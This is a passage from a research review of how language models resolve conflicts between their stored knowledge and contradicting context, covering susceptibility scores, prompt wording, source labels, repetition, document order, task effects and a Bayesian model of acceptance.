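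Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on very large amounts of text may robustly store facts about even rarely mentioned countries, or that the general word counts may not match Qwen's training data. Neither explanation seems sufficient alone, because the four Qwen3 base models with up to 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 36 trillion tokens and did show the effect. Qwen3-14B used memory in less than 3 percent of cases in every frequency group, so any difference between groups would be very small. But its base version used memory in 21 to 32 percent of cases and showed no effect either. Perhaps a model must be both large and trained on a great deal of text to store rare capitals as firmly as common ones.

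Post-training had no consistent effect on memory use. Averaged over the relations, memory use fell by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but rose by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions. For book authors, it fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 points in Ministral-3-8B Instruct. These figures may not predict how the models behave as chatbots. To treat all models alike, the researchers gave them plain text without the usual chat format and read only the first ten tokens of the reply, so the reasoning versions had no room to reason.

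The wording of the question made a greater difference than any of this. The researchers kept the false sentence the same and changed only the text after it. Qwen3-14B never preferred the true capital after "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and its equivalents for other countries, but it did 95 percent of the time when the text continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Changing the wording shifted this rate by more than 80 percentage points in some models of every family except GPT-2, where the shifts ranged from 7 to 16 points. Adding more text in support of the false claim made the models more likely to accept it. A second copy of the false sentence alone raised acceptance to between 85 and 97 percent in every Pythia model.

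A low rate of memory use is therefore poor evidence that a model holds a fact weakly. Qwen3-14B stored the capitals firmly enough to prefer them almost every time, given the right opening words. The lack of a frequency effect may also depend on wording, since the researchers tested for it only with the question-and-answer format.

### Separate scores for the claim and the subject

An acceptance rate depends both on how convincing the claims are and on how firmly the model holds the facts they contradict. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a separate score for each. Write q for a question about a particular subject, c for a context placed before it, and a for a possible answer. The persuasion score of a context is

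persuasion(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ].

Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of the answer after that context, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts in the test. The score is 0 if the context leaves the probabilities at their average. The susceptibility score of a question is the average of the persuasion scores, weighted by how likely each context is:

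susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) · persuasion(c, q).

This equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer.

Suppose only two answers are possible, Warsaw and London, and half of the contexts name each city as the capital of Poland. The model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.9 after a context that names Warsaw and 0.7 after one that names London, so Warsaw's average probability is 0.8. With natural logarithms, the London context has a persuasion score of 0.7 · log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028. The Warsaw context scores about 0.037, and the question's susceptibility is the average of the two scores, about 0.032. For an invented country, the model might give a probability of 0.9 to whichever city the context names. Each city's average probability is then 0.5, and each context scores 0.9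 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.368. The susceptibility is therefore also about 0.368, roughly eleven times as high as for Poland.

In this example the Warsaw context scores higher than the London one, even though the model favours Warsaw in any case. The persuasion score measures how far the probabilities move, in either direction, so it only loosely indicates whether the model accepts the context's answer. Du and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B. For 59 percent of the open questions and 34 percent of the yes-no questions, contexts whose answer the model adopted scored significantly higher than contexts that left its original answer in place.

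To compare susceptibility for familiar and novel subjects, the researchers put 50 real names and 50 invented ones into the same sentence patterns for each of 122 relations, such as a country's official language. Pythia-6.9B's answers were significantly more susceptible for the invented names on 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 yes-no questions. Because both sets of names appeared in the same patterns, differences in topic or wording cannot explain this result. It supports the claim that models take up new facts more readily when nothing they already know contradicts them. The researchers suspect that the remaining questions did not show the effect because the model knew little about the real names either. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, susceptibility did not differ significantly between real and invented names.

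Susceptibility was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with how often a subject and its answer occurred within 50 words of each other in the training data. Common pairs had only low susceptibility scores, while rare pairs had scores from low to high. Frequent exposure thus seems to limit how much a context can influence the model, but rarity does not guarantee that the context will influence it. One reason for the scatter may be that the researchers looked only at next-token probabilities, which cannot distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

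### After the model has committed to an answer

Earlier estimates of resistance to conflicting context range from models keeping their stored answer 47 percent of the time to models following the context 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes that gap to differences in how coherent the false passages were. It also argues that how firmly a model holds a fact matters little when the model only reads a claim, but much more once its own answer is part of the conversation.

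The test used 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works, split into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each false answer was a real name of the right type, as in "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). In one condition, the model read the false sentence and then the question. In another, it first answered the question without the sentence. The user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and asked again. A further test, on 100 of the questions, included an instruction about which source to use. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

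| Model | Claim alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, least-viewed subjects | After its own answer, most-viewed subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
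| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

After giving their own answers, four of the five models were much less likely to accept conflicting information about popular subjects than about less popular ones. In a regression, each increase in a subject's page views by a factor of about 2.7 was associated with 31 to 40 percent lower odds of acceptance, depending on the model. Gemini's effect was no longer significant when the analysis treated hedged replies as a separate outcome. DeepSeek's acceptance rate was low partly because about a quarter of its responses hedged and gave neither answer.

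GPT-5.5 and Claude became more resistant to the false sentence only when their earlier answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. When a single message told the model "You said" followed by its answer, and then gave the false sentence, GPT-5.5 still accepted 98.2 percent of the claims and Claude 94.2 percent. However, only the version with the model's own turn included the words "New source disagrees", which point out the conflict and may account for some of the difference.

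The model's earlier answer is also in the context, so the model may repeat it to stay consistent with the conversation rather than because the fact is firmly stored. Consistency cannot be the whole explanation, because the models gave up their earlier answers more often when the subject was little known. A useful control would put an answer the model does not favour into its earlier turn and test whether the model resists changing it just as much.

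The instructions had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the false answer in 6 to 12 percent of cases. So when these models accepted a lone claim, they usually still had the stored answer. The subject's popularity still mattered under this second instruction, most clearly for the two open-weight models. Llama adopted 55.9 percent of the false answers about the least-viewed subjects and 27.3 percent of those about the most-viewed.

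Page views measure interest in a subject, but the question may concern an obscure fact about it. Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, and many of the wrong answers were probably guesses. The popularity effect may therefore partly reflect whether a model knew the fact at all, which the regression did not control for. In the single-message version, Llama accepted 83.0 percent of false claims when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6 percent when it had been right. The gap was about 2 points or less for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but they accepted nearly everything in that version.

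The scoring looked for matching words, which can miss short surnames and can confuse adopting a name with mentioning it to reject it. Some of the false claims were also so absurd that a model could reject them without a firm memory of the fact. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. These problems are too small to explain a fall from 99 to 8 percent when the instruction changes, but they weaken the popularity effect as evidence about how firmly a model holds a fact.

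In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully what the models know. They tested five recent models on multiple-choice questions, including advanced ones in health, psychology and economics, and kept only those that every model reliably answered correctly without a document. They then added a document that argued for a wrong option. In most tests, the models still chose the document's answer more than half the time, so ignorance cannot be the main reason models so often accept what a document claims. The exception was a set of openly absurd claims, which the models mostly rejected. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict, and those replies were much more likely to give the stored answer.

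Models are still less likely to accept a false answer when they already know the correct one. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, gave eight models false passages about permanent facts, such as birthplaces. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 43.0 percent of the false answers to questions it had answered correctly without a passage, and 77.4 percent of the others. The gap was 26 to 36 percentage points in the three largest models and 4 to 19 in the smaller ones. The researchers describe the effect as small, but their figures show a large one in the bigger models. The comparison holds the kind of question and the style of the passage constant, but it does not completely isolate knowledge, because the facts a model knows probably also concern more famous people.

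### Facts that can change

An informed reader would more readily accept a report that a footballer has changed teams than one that gives the player a different birthplace. Whether a fact can change, which researchers call its mutability, could therefore help a model decide when to trust the context, but early evidence suggested otherwise. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* describes a dataset of static, changing and disputable facts that comes from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same research group. That study estimated how stable each fact was from its edit history in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. It called a fact static if nobody had edited it and changing if it had more than one edit.

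They then gave three models of about 7 billion parameters a passage containing either the original answer or a substitute. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer for 78 percent of static facts and 61 percent of changing ones. The gap was in the same direction for Mistral (19 points) and Qwen2 (17 points). In Llama-2, the number of edits correlated more strongly with how far a passage moved the model (−0.27) than popularity did (0.10). The researchers think that a changing fact leaves several competing answers in the training data, and that the passage has to overcome them all.

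However, the three models knew very few of these facts. Without a passage, they answered between 7 and 13 percent of the questions correctly, so the study mostly measured how readily they adopted answers they didn't already know. Before reading the passages, the models also assigned lower probability to the passages' answers to the changing questions, which could produce the gap even if mutability had no effect. Marjanović and colleagues acknowledge that the relationships are weak. All their predictors together explained about 14 percent of the variation in how much passages changed Llama-2's output.

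*Three Regimes* also looked for an effect of edit history and found none after controlling for popularity. This result is inconclusive because the paper counted all edits to a subject's entry, not just edits to the relevant fact, and most of its questions were about facts that never change, such as who directed a film.

Wallat and colleagues tested more directly whether models consider how likely a fact is to change. They took 2,381 stable facts from Wikidata, such as birthplaces and parents, and 2,350 facts that changed during 2025, mostly sports teams, public offices and awards. All but one of their models had training data that ended before 2025. The prompt told each model to judge whether to trust the passage it was given. A model that used mutability well would accept true updates and reject false claims about stable facts, but the models hardly distinguished the two. GPT-OSS-120B accepted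 63.7 percent of the true updates and 57.8 percent of the false claims. Qwen3-8B accepted more of the false claims (87.2 percent) than of the true updates (80.5 percent).

Six of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers had another model search it for arguments based on whether the fact could change. Depending on the model, between 3 and 36 percent of the reasoning about updated facts included such an argument, compared with at most 1.3 percent for stable facts. GPT-OSS-120B often noticed that a fact was permanent but did not use this to decide. When it read false claims about stable facts, it commented on whether the fact could change in 79 percent of cases, but used the point to decide in only 3.5 percent. Qwen3-8B usually failed earlier, noticing a conflict with its own knowledge in only 17 percent of cases.

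Wallat and colleagues then gave the models the current date and their knowledge cutoff, and asked them to consider the answer's mutability, meaning how likely it was to change over time. In GPT-OSS-120B, the share of reasoning about updated facts that used mutability rose from 20 to 61 percent. The model's acceptance of true updates rose from 63.7 to 74.5 percent, while its acceptance of false claims about stable facts stayed at about 57 percent. The researchers conclude that reasoning about mutability rarely affects the final answer.

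The results for false claims about changeable facts suggest a narrower conclusion. With the new prompt, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 71.6 percent of true updates, up from 51.5 percent, but it also accepted 68.9 percent of invented updates, up from 44.7 percent. Its acceptance of false claims about stable facts rose by only 4 points. The prompt therefore mainly affected answers about facts that can change, making the model more likely to accept a reported change whether or not it was true. This is reasonable up to a point, since knowing that a fact can change isn't enough to tell a real transfer from an invented one. But neither GPT-OSS model became better at rejecting a false birthplace because birthplaces do not change.

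## How wording, source, evidence and task change acceptance

A model can accept a contradictory claim in one prompt and reject it in another, even though its stored answer stays the same. In the *Three Regimes* tests, telling Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini which source to use reversed most of their answers. The claim's wording, its supposed source and the other evidence in the prompt also affect the response, but seldom as much.

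### Swapped names and newly written passages

*Three Regimes* contrasts two estimates from studies published two years apart. In one, models kept their stored answer 47 percent of the time, and in the other, they followed the context 96 percent of the time. In the older study, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They then replaced every mention of the correct answer in the passages with another name of the same type. One edited passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan on 6 April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

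These results varied too widely for a single figure such as 47 percent to summarize them. Models trained on one set of questions gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, while models trained on questions about news did so up to 75 percent of the time. Larger versions of T5 also gave the original answer more often. On questions that were in the training set or shared answers with it, original answers rose from less than 15 percent of all original and substitute answers with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent with 11 billion.

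*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models with two kinds of false passage. Each model first answered a question and wrote a passage supporting its answer. For the first kind, the researchers replaced the answer in that passage with another name, which produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." The models often kept their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. For the second kind, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting the false answer, and the models mostly accepted it. When ChatGPT was given two passages that contradicted its stored answer and none that supported it, it accepted the false answer 96 percent of the time. In the same test, acceptance across the eight models ranged from 84 to 98 percent on simple factual questions, and from 55 to 97 percent on yes-no questions that required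 several steps of reasoning.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. A passage about the Washington Monument still contains clues to Washington after the name has been changed, while a newly written passage contains no such clues. They tested both kinds of passage on the same models, which makes this better evidence than a comparison with the 2021 study would be. But the new passages also included more support for the false answer. One gave the capital of France as Néma, a town in Mauritania, cited an official government website and added that the royal palace was in Néma. The experiment therefore changed coherence, supporting detail and apparent authority together.

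Incoherence is also a poor explanation for much of the 2021 result. People judged 84 percent of the substituted passages fluent, compared with 98 percent of the originals. More importantly, Longpre and colleagues found that T5 answered from memory in 27.1 percent of cases when a question's answer also appeared in its fine-tuning data, but in only 1.5 percent when it did not, even though both groups of passages had the same kind of swapped names. When they added substituted passages to the fine-tuning data, the 27.1 percent fell to 1.9, although the test passages were no more coherent than before.

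T5 also ignored passages more often if many of the passages retrieved for its fine-tuning had lacked the answer, presumably because it had learned that passages were unreliable. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also considered whether the memorised answers came from fine-tuning. Using more realistic substitutes, taken from real alternative answers, it found less reliance on memory for questions whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning therefore probably mattered more than coherence for T5.

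Coherence remains a reasonable explanation for the newer models. Most models in *Three Regimes* accepted nearly all false claims made by swapping a name in a single sentence. These sentences contained few clues to the true answer, but they also contained no argument for the false one. A swapped name alone therefore doesn't make a model reject a claim, and models can accept a false claim without elaborate support.

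The choice of substitute can also matter. When Longpre and colleagues replaced one person's name with another, T5 accepted famous names more readily than obscure ones, at least on questions close to its training data. Yu and colleagues found the opposite for capitals. Both results may be right, since a capital like Beijing is already linked to a particular country, while a famous actor could plausibly be the answer to many questions. When Longpre and colleagues made nonsensical substitutions on the same questions, replacing a date or number with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time.

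### Nineteen ways to state a false claim

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) kept the false claim fixed and changed only how the user expressed it. The paper defined 19 types of expression along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Direct statement, background assumption, supposition, counterfactual, if-then statement, command, question | "Remember that London is the capital of France." |
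| Evidentiality (where the claim comes from) | Authority, another person's belief, hearsay | "I've heard that London is the capital of France." |
| Epistemic stance (how certain the speaker is) | Strong, weak | "The capital of France might be London." |
| Tone | Formal, informal, sarcastic, social media, child-directed, emotional, poetic | "London's totally France's capital, duh." |

They expressed 3,462 false claims in all 19 ways and tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. After a claim such as "London is the capital of France", they asked the model whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. They counted the claim as accepted only if the model answered no to the first question and yes to the second, which kept a general tendency to say yes or no from affecting the result. They analyzed only facts that the model got right without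 the claim, and left out two models that knew too few.

Across the remaining 16 models, six types ranked significantly higher than chance for acceptance: child-directed language, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Counterfactuals, reports of another person's belief, weak stance and questions ranked significantly lower. In the results of the version published at the ACL conference, Du and colleagues list only commands, emotional appeals and authority as the most persuasive types and weak stance as the least. These four findings appear in both versions, so they are probably the safest to rely on.

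Some of the least persuasive expressions do not assert the claim. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true while Paris is the capital, so a model that still answers Paris has understood the sentence. "Suppose London is the capital of France" asks the model to adopt the claim, so a model that then agrees may be cooperating rather than making an error. Comparisons between direct statements, commands and appeals to authority are more informative, because the speaker presents the claim as true in all three. The significance test compared the types by their rank within each model, so it shows that some phrasings persuade more consistently than others, but not how much more persuasive they are.

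Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer claims than smaller ones, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models accepted most claims at every size. Instruction tuning usually lowered acceptance, though in Qwen3-8B acceptance rose by 18.1 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues found similar differences between model families, so it is too early to state a general rule about how post-training affects acceptance.

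### Stored knowledge, users and documents

In a real conversation the user may claim one thing and a retrieved document another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. They asked each question in 13 ways:

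- once with no outside claim;
- four times with a single claim, either right or wrong, from either a user or a document;
- eight times with one claim from each, covering every combination of right and wrong in both orders.

They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each source affected the answer:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β_P·P + δ_U·U + β_U·U·U⁺ + δ_D·D + β_D·D·D⁺.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and P is 1 if the model answered correctly with no outside claim. U is 1 if the user makes a claim, and D is 1 if the document does. U⁺ and D⁺ are 1 if the corresponding claim is correct. The odds ratio for a source, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a correct answer, is e^(β_P) for stored knowledge, e^(δ_U + β_U) for a correct claim from a user and e^(δ_D + β_D) for a correct claim from a document. For GPT-4o on common-sense questions, the three ratios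 were about 70, 7.9 and 10.5.

Stored knowledge had the most influence on average, followed by documents and then users. Stored knowledge made up 44.3 percent of the sum of the three odds ratios, but its share ranged from 79 percent for GPT-4o on common sense to 7 percent for the base version of Llama 3 8B on mathematics. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, though the difference was usually small, and the ratio of user to document influence averaged 0.895. The ratio was lowest in a small Qwen3 reasoning model, at 0.43. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, users clearly had more influence than documents, with a ratio of 1.55.

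The regression ratios measure how much a correct claim helps, but Li and colleagues also measured which source misleads models more. In one comparison, models that had been right on their own kept their answer in 41 percent of cases when a user contradicted them and in 31 percent when a document did. Documents therefore had more influence than users when they were wrong, as well as when they were right. Although stored knowledge plays a large role, the models abandoned a correct answer more often than they kept it in both cases. Depending on the question set and the source, between 67 and 96 percent of the models were "impressionable", meaning they accepted at least half of the useful corrections but resisted fewer than half of the false claims.

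Post-training increased the preference for documents. The average ratio of user to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models, which had favoured users before post-training, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. Qwen3 also favoured documents more when it reasoned before answering (0.80) than when it did not (0.89). Li and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards reliance on authoritative sources, but they did not test this. One exception was Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where the ratio rose from 0.76 in the base model to 0.97 without reasoning and 0.99 with it.

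A claim's source label mattered less when the claim was more specific. The simplest claims inserted an answer into a stock sentence, while the more specific ones, written by GPT-4o, referred to details of the question. With the specific claims, the odds ratio for stored knowledge fell from 25.7 to 13.7 on common sense and from 14.7 to 12.0 on mathematics. The ratio of user to document influence rose to 0.97 and 0.99, respectively, so the two sources had almost equal influence. These results somewhat support Xie and colleagues' view that natural, relevant text persuades models, although specificity is not quite the same as coherence.

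Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, kept its correct answers against false claims in 56.5 percent of cases when told to rely only on stored knowledge, up from 45.3 percent without that instruction, and it accepted correct claims as readily as before. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After Li and colleagues trained the non-reasoning version on all 13 arrangements of claims, it kept 67 percent of its correct answers against a false claim, up from 18 percent. But it also accepted only 65 percent of useful corrections, down from 92 percent, so some of the new resistance was to outside claims in general. All these results come from short, artificial claims and multiple-choice questions, and most of the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not point out a disagreement.

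### Repetition, order and balanced evidence

A search engine usually returns several documents, some of which may support the model's stored answer. Xie and colleagues varied how many passages supported or opposed that answer. ChatGPT gave its stored answer in 3.7 percent of cases when two passages opposed it and none supported it, and in 30 percent when two opposed it and one supported it. It did so in 43 percent of cases with one passage on each side and 63 percent with two on each side. GPT-4 favoured its stored answer more strongly, choosing it in half of cases when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one.

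The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already believes. That may be too harsh, because a model with some reason to trust its stored answer should still lean towards it when the evidence on both sides is equally good. ChatGPT's shift from 43 to 63 percent is harder to justify, since the balance of passages did not change. However, the larger sets also included human-written passages, such as extracts from Wikipedia, so the added evidence may have differed in quality.

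The order of passages greatly affected some of these models and barely affected others. Llama 2 7B strongly favoured the last passage. It gave its stored answer in 33 percent of cases when the passage supporting that answer came first, and in 83 percent when the opposing passage came first. PaLM 2 also favoured the last passage, ChatGPT slightly favoured the first, and GPT-4 changed by less than 2 percentage points. Even irrelevant passages could displace stored knowledge. When Llama 2 7B received one passage unrelated to the question, it gave an irrelevant answer 92 percent of the time to questions it had previously answered from memory.

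*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studied repetition with real web pages. GPT-4o wrote yes-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and Google searches supplied evidence for both answers. The final set had 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents. Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then counted how often it flipped after the model read some. The general test used documents from both sides. Two other tests, on 200 questions, used only documents that opposed the model's first answer. One gave the model different documents, and the other gave it paraphrases of a single document.

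| Model | Flips in the general test | Flips with different opposing documents | Flips with paraphrases of one opposing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading paraphrases of one document than after reading different documents. When they did change, however, it took more paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2 on average) than different documents (1.3 to 1.5). Naphade compares the effect of repetition to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly, and concludes that models treat repetition as if it were agreement between sources.

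The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the table. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, only Gemini's gap of 12 points would clearly exceed chance variation on 200 questions. The smaller gaps are more credible because the models answered the same questions in both tests, and all four gaps are in the same direction. But the two kinds of evidence may not have been equal in quantity or quality. The tests allowed up to ten documents, but an average question had fewer than five on each side, so the models may often have seen fewer different documents than paraphrases. Three quarters of the documents were also weak. One document labelled as evidence against the economic benefits of diamond mining is little more than a reference to a journal article. Ten paraphrases of a relevant paragraph could reasonably move a model further than a mixture of good and irrelevant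 documents.

When Naphade gave the models one document on each side before adding more, they changed their answers less often and needed more evidence to do so. In Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrases also lost much of their advantage over different documents, but they remained more persuasive in some tests of smaller models. Including an opposing view may therefore make models less easily swayed by repetition, though not reliably. Document order had a small effect in this setup, with Llama-3.1-70B 3.5 percent more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first.

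Models cannot reliably report which document influenced them. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would most change its decision, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document for 26 percent of questions, compared with about 11 percent expected from guessing among an average of nine documents. Its reports were therefore better than chance, but far too inaccurate to replace testing by removal.

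### The same conflict in different tasks

Most of these experiments ask a model for one answer and leave it to choose between sources. *Task Matters*, which supplied the earlier example of the grooves on Phobos, instead kept the facts constant and changed what the model had to do with them. The final version of *Task Matters*, published in 2026, tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open-weight models on five tasks:

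- copy the sentence that answers the question from a passage;
- answer only from the passage;
- ignore the passage and answer from stored knowledge;
- combine the passage with stored knowledge and give both answers;
- read two conflicting passages and report both answers.

The researchers began with questions that had at least two acceptable answers in existing datasets. They asked each model in several wordings whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. The passage in the prompt then agreed with the model's answer, supported the other real answer (a plausible contradiction), or contained an implausible contradiction that GPT-4o had written. In every task except copying, the model gave an explanation and then chose from four options.

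Contradictions hardly reduced copying accuracy, and several models copied slightly better from implausible passages. Kochelka and colleagues likewise found that models can restate false facts almost as faithfully as true ones. The next two tasks gave very different results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the open-weight models.

| Model | Use only the passage: it agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction | Ignore the passage: it agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
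|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

When the models had to use only the passage, a plausible contradiction lowered their accuracy by 8 to 37 points. In this task, GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points with implausible passages. When the models had to ignore the passage, a plausible contradiction lowered accuracy by 26 to 51 points in the open-weight models and by 55 in GPT-5.2, from 89.2 to 33.7 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 71.8 percent when the contradiction was implausible. The same models relied too much on memory when they had to use the passage and too much on the passage when they had to ignore it.

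An instruction to ignore a passage does not remove it from the context. The passage can still affect every later step of the calculation, and the model has to discount it while writing an explanation and choosing an option. To test whether the instruction was simply too weak, the researchers gave Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B gentle, neutral and forceful versions. When Mistral had to ignore the passage, the forceful version raised its accuracy from 15 to 23 percent with plausible contradictions and from 47 to 55 percent with agreeing passages, so accuracy was still 32 percentage points lower with contradictions. The forceful wording lowered OLMo's average over all the tasks from 45 to 31 percent.

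The models may also have had good reason to change their answers. Plausible contradictions in this study were real answers from real sources, and some questions were obscure, such as the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. A model that consistently accepts "fishing" when asked yes-no questions may still have low confidence in that answer. This could explain why GPT-5.2 failed so often here, while GPT-5.5 rarely gave the false answer when instructed in *Three Regimes* to use its own knowledge. The models and prompts also differed, and the prompt in *Three Regimes* warned that the document might contain errors.

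The finding that contradictory passages lower accuracy is more secure than the finding that plausible contradictions lower it more. It has an exception, though. In the test of instruction strength, Mistral did better with contradictory passages than with agreeing ones when it had to use only the passage, the reverse of its main result. When the researchers repeated the analysis on questions that the models always answered correctly with an agreeing passage, contradictions still lowered accuracy, but implausible passages did more harm than plausible ones when the model had to ignore them. Some figures in this repeat analysis look odd. OLMo2-7B scored exactly 100, 50, 33.3 and 25 percent in three of the tasks, which may be an effect of how the averages were calculated.

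Plausibility did not have a consistent effect in the other tasks either. The final version of *Task Matters* dropped an earlier version's conclusion that models favour the more plausible of two competing passages. The earlier version relied on models scoring higher when an implausible passage accompanied the one that matched their stored knowledge. But the task rewarded models for reporting both answers, so a higher score did not mean that they had chosen the plausible one. The open-weight models rarely reported both. With plausible contradictions, they selected exactly the two expected answers in 0 to 2 percent of cases when they had to combine a passage with stored knowledge, and in 0 to 10 percent when the prompt contained both passages.

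The researchers then added an explanation of why the contradictory answer was correct. This usually helped when the task was to use the passage, raising Qwen2.5-14B's score from 70.2 to 85.5 percent. When the task was to ignore the passage, its score fell from 25.7 to 4.1 percent. To test whether the added length caused these changes, they also repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the explained version. Repetition helped about as much as the explanation when models had to use the passage, and hurt less when they had to ignore it.

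Repetition was more clearly harmful when the model had to report two answers. When each conflicting passage appeared once, the model named only the contradictory answer in 23 percent of its errors. This share rose to 48 percent when the contradictory passage was repeated, but stayed at 23 percent with an explanation. The result agrees with Naphade's and with the effect of a second copy of the false sentence in the capitals test. The repeated text was identical, so better or more varied evidence cannot account for the change.

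Conflict also affects models that grade other models' answers. On 50 examples, two people agreed with each other more closely (a chance-corrected score of 0.90) than GPT-4o agreed with them (0.79). One question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The model being graded also said yes, but it followed a false passage it had been given and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o's task was to check the reply against the reference answer, but it marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

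## Acceptance as the weighing of evidence against a prior

The firmness of a stored fact, the reliability of a source and the number of sources can all change whether a model accepts a claim. Bayes' rule gives the way an ideal reasoner would combine them. Write A for a possible answer, such as London being the capital of Poland, and s for the event that a source states it. In odds form the rule is

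P(A | s) / P(not A | s) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(s | A) / P(s | not A)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which compare the answer with all its alternatives before the reasoner hears the source. The second is the likelihood ratio, how many times more likely the source is to state A if A is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prior.

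Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, all cities, and a source names the right one 90 percent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other 99. If London is right, the source names it with probability 0.9. If another city is right, the source names London with probability 0.1/99, or about 0.001. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / (0.1/99) = 891.

A reasoner with no stored answer gives every city 1 percent, so the prior odds for London are 1 to 99. The source's statement multiplies those odds by 891, which raises them to 9 to 1 and puts London at 90 percent. If the reasoner instead starts with Warsaw at 99 percent and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over the other 99 cities, London starts at about 0.01 percent. The same statement still multiplies London's odds by 891, but that raises them to only about 0.09 to 1. London ends at about 8 percent, and Warsaw falls to about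 91 percent.

An ideal reasoner would therefore accept novel facts more readily than contradictory ones, as the central claim predicts. The statement is equally strong evidence in both cases, and only the prior differs. Because an acceptance rate reflects both the prior and the evidence, a low rate alone doesn't show that the reasoner ignored the context or reasoned badly. If q is the reasoner's confidence in its stored answer and r is the source's reliability, London becomes more probable than Warsaw only when r/(1 − r) is greater than q/(1 − q). This simplifies to r > q, so the reasoner should change its answer when the source is more reliable than its own memory.

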